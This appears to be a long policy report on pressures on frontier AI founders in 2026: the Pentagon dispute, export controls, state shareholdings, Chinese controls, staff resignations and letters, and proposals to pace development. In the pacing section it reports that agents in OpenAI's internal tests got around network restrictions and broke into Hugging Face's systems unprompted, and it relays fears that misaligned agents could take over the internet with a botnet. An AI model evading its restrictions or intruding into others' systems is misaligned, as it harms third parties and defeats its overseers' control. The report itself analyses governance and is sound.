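Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA treats the dispute as a test of company structure in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026), whose abstract appeared on LexBlog. OpenAI has the most elaborate structure for protecting its mission of any frontier company, but it did not visibly resist the government. Anthropic's structure was less elaborate, but its leader was willing to risk the whole business. Goldblatt attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

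Two law and governance scholars, Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, take the opposite view in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under a nonprofit body, so that feature can't explain the difference between them. But OpenAI's foundation shares in the profits and spends them on charity, so OpenAI can present a military contract as a way to fund cures for diseases. Anthropic's trust governs the company but takes no profits, which makes a controversial contract harder to justify. Menter's *Beyond Statements* (2026) also credits Anthropic's trust with helping Amodei to refuse.

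The timing weakens Menter's argument. The trust did not gain a majority of Anthropic's board until April 14, nearly seven weeks after Amodei's refusal, so the trustees could not have forced the decision or protected Amodei from the other directors. OpenAI's leaders chose to sign the Pentagon contract, although the foundation's safety committee has the legal power to block company actions on safety and security, as Fried and Reiter note. Nobody has reported that the committee tried to change the contract.

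Eldar and Ørberg's argument about incentives is harder to dismiss, but one military contract is small compared with OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year. OpenAI's foundation stood to lose far more than the contract if the government acted against the company, and Anthropic's investors had the same reason to want a settlement.

The evidence favours Goldblatt on legal form, but two companies can't show that conviction was the cause. OpenAI also negotiated under different conditions, since it could watch what was happening to Anthropic. It says it holds the same limits and won better protection for them. If so, its leaders disagreed with Amodei about method rather than principle. Amodei had written about surveillance and autonomous weapons before the ultimatum, so the refusal isn't the only evidence of the conviction meant to explain it. But a few months earlier he had compromised his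 principles over investment from Gulf governments, when refusing it would have cost Anthropic much more than the Pentagon contract was worth.

Refusing was easier for Anthropic because it had raised $30 billion that same month. Judge Lin's injunction came four weeks after the announcement. A founder with equal conviction but little cash, and with the government as main customer, might have lost the company by refusing.

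### Export controls as a brake on releases

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from the market. Anthropic wanted to keep selling them but complied. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, as the Greek news site Newsbeast reported, and the models returned on July 1.

Export controls let the US government require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, or gives controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States. A company that sells a model over the internet has users almost everywhere and often can't tell which of them are foreign, so a rule about exports can easily end up restricting all its users.

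Founders also have a weaker defence in court against export controls than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary review that lets judges strike down an agency's action as arbitrary, one of the grounds for Lin's ruling. A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution, but that case could easily take longer than 19 days.

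That summer, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to restrict the initial launch. The government did not have to issue an order. A founder who has just seen the Commerce Department remove a rival's best products knows what might follow a refusal.

### Voluntary access or a licence

An executive order that June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Agencies could then look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, while the company still had time to fix them. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

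*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the administration's arrangement amounts to a licensing system in practice. The events of the summer support this view. Companies show their models to officials before release, officials can ask for limits, and Commerce has a tool it has already used against a company. Founders who must get the government's agreement to avoid a forced withdrawal therefore need something very like a licence.

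Unlike with a real licence, companies can legally decline to take part in the arrangement. A licensing law would also normally state what a model must pass, how long officials may take and how to appeal, but The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Founders may therefore have less protection than under formal licensing, because they can't show that they have met an unpublished standard. Officials gain flexibility, which is useful when models' abilities change every few months, but they can also use it to favour one company over another.

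On September 29 Trump and the heads of leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

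The audits will be weaker at the start because the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled the minimum that auditors should check. The companies will also pay the auditors, as they do for financial audits, but financial audits work tolerably well because the law requires them and punishes false statements. A founder could leave the Accord without breaking any law, although the events of June make that look risky. A stronger law seems unlikely soon, since Trump told foreign leaders in November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

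### The US government as a shareholder

The Trump administration began taking shares in strategically important companies in the summer of 2025. In July the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and became its largest shareholder. In August the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share.

The government's leverage in the Intel deal came from unpaid grants and a public attack by the president, both of which it used before it owned any shares. On August 7, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past investments in China. Tan went to the White House, and by August 22 the government had its shares and Tan had kept his job. The government paid with $5.7 billion in grants that it had awarded to Intel but not yet handed over, and $3.2 billion from a programme for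 secure military chips. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

The US government took the opposite approach with US Steel. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it in June 2025, the government received a single "golden share", which has almost no financial value but lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad or closing certain plants. A golden share would be a more serious threat to a founder than a 10% stake, because a founder with supervoting shares could outvote the stake but not override the veto.

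The US government has also used its power as a regulator to get a share of companies' revenue without taking stock. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licences.

Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said after the Intel deal that more government stakes were likely. Proposals for public ownership of AI companies predate the deal. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman suggested taxing every large company 2.5% of its market value each year, payable in shares, and giving the shares to a fund that would pay all adult citizens. If a company issued new shares equal to 2.5% of its total every year for ten years, the fund would own about 22% of it (1 − 1/1.025¹⁰). Altman wanted the fund to spread wealth rather than give officials control, but whoever voted its shares would still have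 major influence over any company without supervoting stock.

OpenAI has been more careful about taking government money itself. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. After a public outcry, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. A government that guaranteed the debt could reasonably have claimed a say in how the company spent the money.

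### How the Chinese state limits founders

A government can limit a founder who holds a majority of the votes, as China did with Jack Ma, who co-founded the online shopping company Alibaba and controlled the payments company Ant Group. In October 2020 Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. On November 3, two days before Ant's shares were due to start trading, the authorities stopped the listing, which would have raised about $37 billion. Ma largely disappeared from public view for months. In January 2023 Ant announced that his voting power would fall from more than 50% to about 6%.

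The Chinese state rarely needs to own much of a company to influence it. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. DeepSeek's only outside investor with voting rights is a state shareholder, which holds a similarly small stake. Such stakes give officials information and a voice in meetings, but their power to compel a company comes from elsewhere.

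The Chinese government limits founders partly through permits. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow published rules on content. Most must also pass a security assessment and register the model, so their founders can release a chatbot to the public only after officials are satisfied with its answers on politics. Companies also need official approval to list their shares, as DeepSeek plans to do.

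Officials have also pushed founders towards Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that persistent technical problems delayed the model and forced the company to return to Nvidia's chips for training. If the report is right, official pressure set DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, back by months without any formal order.

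China's treatment of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, shows how far a government can go in limiting founders. The founders had moved the company's headquarters from China to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials opened a review. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that they had barred two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal. The founders and the buyer both wanted the sale and the company was legally based abroad, but this did not protect the deal once two of the founders were in China.

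Travel limits give the state a personal hold over founders that Western investors and suppliers lack. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. Liang has also received more welcome attention, including a seat at President Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders in February 2025. A founder in that position has strong reasons to anticipate what officials want.

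### What governments need from founders

Governments depend on these companies too. While Trump's ban was formally in effect, the US government was negotiating to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Amodei met White House officials on April 17, 2026, and news reports cited in Lin's ruling said the NSA and NASA had begun using the model. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites reports that American forces had used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude, which suggests removing it immediately would have hurt the Pentagon.

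Anthropic gained from this dependence, but not enough to change the Pentagon's terms, because other suppliers accepted them. Civilian agencies and the NSA wanted Mythos, which few other companies could match, and they dealt with Anthropic on much friendlier terms.

Founders and their companies also spend money to shape the rules. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates on the other side. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had more direct success. The government had stopped the company's H20 chip sales to China in April 2025, but agreed to let them resume in July, a few days after Huang met Trump.

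Personal access to a politician helps a founder only while the politician stays friendly, and it gives the founder no rights when the politician changes position. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warned investors that its public views on AI could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, lost government contracts and visa decisions that affect its staff. Most founders would face less risk if they kept quiet about their views.

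## Universities, researchers and staff

Universities train many of the researchers founders need, but they have no power over founders comparable to that of the US government, which could make Anthropic withdraw its best models with one order. Researchers gain some power once a company has hired them, because they can leave for a competitor, criticise the company in public or refuse to work on a project.

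### What academic networks give founders

A doctoral student in AI spends about five years learning to run experiments, publishing papers with colleagues and working under a supervisor whose recommendation other people trust. If the student later founds a company, those contacts can provide partners, staff and credibility with investors.

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company around the time they won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Google bought it in 2013 for a reported $44 million after an auction. The company had no product, so Google was paying for the three people and their reputation. Two years later, Altman and Brockman, who had both left university without a degree, needed someone researchers would follow to OpenAI, and Sutskever's reputation let him fill that role. *Wired* reported in 2016 that Yoshua Bengio, who wanted to keep his professorship, drew up a list of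 the field's best researchers for Brockman to approach.

Demis Hassabis found a co-founder for DeepMind through his academic network. He finished a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London in 2009, then worked at the Gatsby unit there, which Hinton had once run. Shane Legg was a researcher in the unit, and the two started DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Their money came from elsewhere, and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference on superintelligence.

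Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a doctorate in physics from Princeton and got his first AI job at a Baidu laboratory in California run by Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor. He later published papers with five of his six co-founders before they all left OpenAI. The sixth is his sister, Daniela. One of those papers, from 2020, measured how predictably language models improve with more computing and data, and its first author was Jared Kaplan, a physicist from Johns Hopkins University. Much of this work took place inside companies, but they had adopted the academic practice of publishing under individual names, which let researchers build reputations they could take with them.

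Founders without research training can gain academic connections by hiring people who have them. In 2013 Zuckerberg recruited Yann LeCun, who kept his professorship at New York University, to start Facebook's AI laboratory. Liang Wenfeng, who studied engineering at Zhejiang University, staffed DeepSeek largely with recent graduates of leading Chinese universities. None of these universities got a vote or a veto in the companies. Stanford's licence to Google gave the university more of a hold over the company than any of these personal ties did.

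### Which side depends on the other

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson wrote that industry was pulling ahead of universities in people, computing power and models. About 70% of new AI doctoral graduates in North America went to companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010.

The movement of graduates has since changed direction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these counts of new AI doctoral graduates in the United States and Canada, from a survey of university departments:

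| Year | To industry | To academia | To government | Industry's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Industry's share for 2024 falls to about 63% if the total includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other work. Companies hired almost the same number in 2024 as in 2022, while academia took most of the increase. Stanford HAI says this challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities. The same counts could also mean that companies stopped expanding their hiring of new graduates, and they don't show which explanation is right.

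Universities still build few notable AI models. Of the 95 that Stanford HAI counted in 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. But academics wrote 68% of AI papers in 2024, and the number of industry papers among the hundred most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Companies are publishing less of what they know, which may explain part of that fall. The developers of 80 of the 95 notable models did not release the training code, so academics can't reproduce the work.

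Nobody has a good count of how much computing power universities own. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, but it breaks the total down by chip designer rather than owner. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which serves scientists in every field, has roughly 24,000 chips. If each counts as one H100, JUPITER has about 0.14% of the total.

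Resource dependence theory helps explain why founders can rely on universities without having to obey them. Trained people are important to an AI company, and there are few other places to get them. But a university cannot decide where its graduates work, and if one department barred recruiters, the companies would hire from others. Companies, however, can withdraw what they give universities.

Founders depend on trained people, which gives those people power. They are also becoming harder to replace from abroad. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017.

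### Whether company money changes what academics say

Many academics who study AI take money from the companies they might criticise. In a 2021 paper, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of AI faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

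That shows how common the money is but not its effect. Some evidence suggests that it is linked to a narrower choice of subjects. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020) that AI papers involving companies covered a smaller range of topics than purely academic papers and were more influential. Company researchers concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing, and did less work on the social and ethical effects of AI. However, companies may simply choose to work with academics who already share their interests.

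The evidence on whether industry funding affects researchers' conclusions comes mainly from medicine. A 2003 review in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* found that industry-sponsored studies had 3.6 times the odds of reaching a conclusion favourable to industry, compared with other studies. Nobody has shown an effect of that size in AI research. AI papers rarely test whether a single product works, so a sponsor has less to gain from any one result. It would gain more if researchers didn't ask critical questions, and unasked questions are much harder to count.

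In 2021 the philanthropic organisation of Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged $500 million to Harvard for an institute to study natural and artificial intelligence. Joan Donovan, who researched online disinformation at Harvard, alleged in 2023 that the university had closed her project to protect its relationship with donors connected to Meta. Harvard denied this and said the project lacked a faculty member to lead it.

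### What it costs to resign

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which usually vest, meaning employees receive them in portions over several years. An employee who leaves early keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. At Anthropic, no shares vest in the first six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Suppose a researcher receives $4.8 million in shares on joining. The shares vest over four years at $100,000 a month, except that the first six months' worth vests all at once at the six-month mark. By resigning, the researcher would give up the unvested shares shown below.

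| Resigns after | Vested, at the original price | Unvested, at the original price | Unvested, if the price has tripled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | $0 | $4.8 million | $14.4 million |
| 6 months | $0.6 million | $4.2 million | $12.6 million |
| 2 years | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $7.2 million |
| 3½ years | $4.2 million | $0.6 million | $1.8 million |

A researcher who quits after four months gives up the $600,000 that two more months of work would have brought. Leaving also becomes more expensive as the share price rises, because the grant is a fixed number of shares. If the price has tripled after two years, the researcher is earning $300,000 a month in stock.

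The cost of leaving depends on where the researcher goes next. If a competitor offers new shares at the original rate of $100,000 a month, moving after two years costs the researcher $4.8 million over the following two years ($7.2 million minus $2.4 million). A rich competitor could offer the full $7.2 million and remove the cost. Someone who leaves the industry because they think the work is dangerous gets no such offer and loses all $7.2 million. Unvested stock therefore discourages resignations on principle much more than moves to a rival.

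Vested shares also discourage public criticism, because former employees keep them and lose money if the criticism hurts the company. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After *Vox* published the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the threat and released former staff from the agreements. Pressure worked in this case because the terms were embarrassing and OpenAI lost almost nothing by dropping them.

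Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the person who challenges a risky decision should not depend on it going ahead for pay or promotion. Few people at a frontier company meet that test when most of them own shares. The same concern underlies the "superstakeholders" argument in the *Harvard Law Review*. A stock market listing somewhat reduces staff's financial dependence on the company, because they can eventually sell their vested shares and invest elsewhere.

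### The co-founders who left Thinking Machines

Mira Murati can outvote all the other directors of Thinking Machines together, but that doesn't stop staff from leaving. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, according to eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders*. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit, but OpenAI said the hiring had been under way for several weeks, as Kahn and Goldman reported. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, later stepped down and also rejoined OpenAI.

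Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* gives several reasons why founders of AI companies leave so easily. Many are researchers at heart, and the laboratories do such similar work that moving to a competitor may hardly feel like a defection. Starting an AI company has also been easy, so founders are less invested in seeing it through. Shares in one startup do little to keep them when nearly every AI startup looks lucrative and they can sell some of their stock early. Axios had suggested that investors write stricter retention terms into their deals, but the terms became looser.

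Companies have little legal power to stop staff from leaving for a competitor. California, where most of the American laboratories are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid it. Britain enforces them within limits, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff there on paid leave for up to a year.

Murati still had control of the company, but the departures weakened it, and its funding talks failed soon afterwards. At OpenAI in November 2023, the staff's threat to leave was enough to bring Altman back.

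### Speaking out in 2026

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on July 28, 2026. By early August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, so it was not simply a case of staff pressing their employers. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter made its request to governments, so no founder had to do anything in response.

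Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September was more confrontational. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff did not grasp the stakes, while Anthropic's did but believed they had to reach superintelligence first. Coxon told Axios that they had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead the company to cut corners later.

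Coxon left Anthropic two months before any shares would have vested and so, as Coxon pointed out, had no reason to talk up the company's value. That makes the warning more credible than the same warning from someone with millions of dollars in Anthropic stock. Coxon still holds OpenAI shares, which would lose value if people took the warning seriously.

Two people who stayed at Anthropic then backed parts of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" (quoted in Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*), but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Nobody has reported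 that Anthropic punished either of them. Few companies preparing to list their shares would tolerate such statements, so this is some evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak freely. But Amodei, the chief executive, had already warned publicly about the same danger, so Hubinger and Marks were not contradicting him.

Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slower pace and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, a promise Altman also made. Coxon's resignation may not have prompted the call, because Amodei had already signed the July letter, and two months of security incidents with the companies' own models had given everyone a reason to act. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training to investigate those incidents, partly in response to growing concern among staff. Yet OpenAI had begun training a more powerful model on August 28.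 Nobody has shown that either company dropped or delayed a model because of Coxon, Hubinger or Marks.

### Letters against military work

In 2018, Google's staff won the best-known fight over military work. The company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition, some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

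OpenAI's staff had partial success in 2026. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist the military's demands around the time of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). OpenAI added its clause against tracking Americans within days, but it kept the contract. Staff pressure probably helped to get the clause, though lost customers may have mattered as much.

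On April 27, 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. They argued that Google couldn't monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google signed an agreement to do such work at 4 p.m. that day, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The letter eventually had about a thousand signatures, and the company told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

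The terms were also weaker than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, said publicly that they had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

Nolan's interviews suggest several reasons why a method that worked in 2018 failed in 2026. Layoffs and the prospect that AI will replace some engineers have weakened threats to resign. After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Some staff didn't know the company was negotiating. Other AI companies had accepted the same terms, so Google could say refusing would change little.

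Google also had more to lose by giving in to employees than it had over Maven. That contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, a trivial amount for Google, although executives hoped for more. By April 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing these terms, and Google sells the government far more than AI models. The thousand employees who signed, out of well over 100,000, could not threaten Google with a comparable loss. OpenAI's staff were nearly unanimous in 2023, and they were trying to bring back their founder rather than overturn a founder's decision.

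Ethical objections can still change Google's decisions when the stakes are smaller. In February 2026, Google dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. Google made that decision before the April letter and didn't announce it.

Some of DeepMind's British staff are trying to give their objections legal standing through union recognition. The Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them in May 2026. Google refused but agreed to talks (LBC, *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*). On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles such disputes, to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing *Wired*. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

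The vote had not taken place by December 1. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, particularly work that could help armies to automate killing. If they won the vote, Google would have to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not business strategy. Staff would gain a right to refuse work only if Google agreed to it voluntarily, and even then the company could give the project to someone else.

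## Who decides the pace of development

Employees can sign letters or resign, but the people who run a frontier company decide how fast it works. Over two days in September 2026, leaders at four of these companies publicly agreed that AI was developing too fast. None said how much his own company would slow down.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on September 12, about two months before Anthropic listed. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, agents in the company's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. They did little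 damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how AI goes wrong. He now believes that one or two extra years, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't want companies to stop training. By "pacing" he means that they take enough time to align and protect their models, and that outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

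1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, permanent access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Parts of this could break antitrust law, so they would need the government's help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check the other.

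Anthropic committed itself only to the first step of the plan, which brings in outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops, and that Anthropic can remove sensitive information from their reports but can't cut a finding for being unfavourable. It adds that the evaluators can check what Anthropic does but don't slow the company down, and that the steps that would do so depend on rivals and governments.

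### What the other founders committed to

| | Reply to the essay | What his company would do without waiting for others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, OpenAI | Agreed | Admit outside evaluators, and argue in writing that major training runs are safe before starting them |
| Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Right direction, details open | Nothing |

Altman disagreed with Amodei about the need to wait, writing that OpenAI could begin without an antitrust exemption or a new law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* He also said that earlier safety policies had focused on finished models, while much of the risk now arises during training. OpenAI therefore writes an explicit safety case before any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) that it expects to raise capabilities a lot, according to Infobae's *Sam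 Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). Altman said that progress should be slower than it could be, but gave no figure.

Hassabis pointed to a proposal he had published in July. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) describes a proposed US standards body with federal oversight and industry funding, much like FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. It would take the decision about pace away from founders, but only once it exists. Hassabis had stopped running DeepMind day to day in August, so he may not have been able to commit Google to anything.

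Musk promised less than any of the other founders, although he has the most formal control and nobody at SpaceX could have stopped him from promising more.

### When slowing alone pays

Rosenbacke and colleagues claim that a company gains nothing by pausing alone. This claim has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios also used the term for the AI labs in July.

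Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100 and split it evenly if they move at the same speed. If one races while the other slows down, the racing company takes 20 from the slower one. Each company that races also makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of 15 to each of the two companies.

| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A slows** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 15, B gets 55 |
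| **A races** | A gets 55, B gets 15 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

If B slows, A gets 50 by slowing and 55 by racing. If B races, A gets 15 by slowing and 20 by racing. A gets 5 more by racing in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both companies therefore race and get 20 each, although each would get 50 if both slowed.

A company benefits from racing whenever g, what it takes from its rival by racing alone, is greater than c, the expected loss to itself from disaster that it avoids by slowing.

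Companies race when they think g, the gain from winning, is large. If they expect the winner to take the whole market, g is 50 and only a very large fear of disaster would outweigh it. Donald Trump has said that "Whoever wins AI, wins". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a belief like this reduces the scope for agreement more than any other factor.

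They also race when they think c is small. If B would build the same dangerous model a few weeks later anyway, A makes the world hardly any safer by waiting, so c is close to zero. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe this version.

Slowing becomes the better choice if any of three things changes.

If a company that slows earns an extra 10 from customers who trust it to be safe, slowing beats racing by 5, whatever the rival does. Amodei relies on a similar idea, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that when recruits join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But this is evidence about hiring rather than customers, and it comes from the person with the most reason to believe it. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect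 hospitals and banks to favour suppliers whose decisions they can defend, but only if those customers start asking who checked the model.

A company that is months ahead can lose a few weeks and still have the best model. If slowing lowers its payoff by 5 instead of 20, it gets 30 if it slows while its rival races and 20 if both race. Each delay uses up some of the lead, though, so the company can't keep slowing indefinitely.

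**Companies can check whether rivals keep an agreement.** A company that catches its rival cheating can start racing too. If the numbers in the table are monthly, the cheating company gains 5 a month until it is caught, then loses 30 a month compared with keeping the agreement. Over a year, it comes out ahead only if the cheating stays hidden for more than about ten months. If g is 45, it comes out ahead after six months, so a bigger prize requires faster detection.

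Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that it expected to slow or pause development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Lawfare used that statement to illustrate that competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, and that this uncertainty discourages them from even discussing such an agreement.

Measuring the pace is also hard. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improvement with the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express replied that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1987 agreement mentioned by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which let American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's missile sites, may be a closer precedent. Embedded evaluators would do a similar job, at least among American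 companies.

OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, a number that companies could compare. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, here in a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Lower is better, and the number has fallen from about 0.99 to about 0.76. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that scores are hard to compare because companies train on different data and divide text differently, and that the measure may miss gains from later stages of training.

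### Delays that companies chose

Companies have chosen to slow down several times, and how much they lost by doing so varied a lot. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude and kept it in testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it was already famous when Claude came out in March 2023. Claude might not have won that market even if Anthropic had released it first.

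Anthropic was in a much stronger position when it held back Mythos from February to June 2026, with a lead long enough to absorb the delay. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Selected organisations had the model from April, and Anthropic's revenue still grew 47% in the third quarter.

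OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, while Meta sped up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says a further pause in September, covering training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, had "a real competitive cost", but doesn't say how large.

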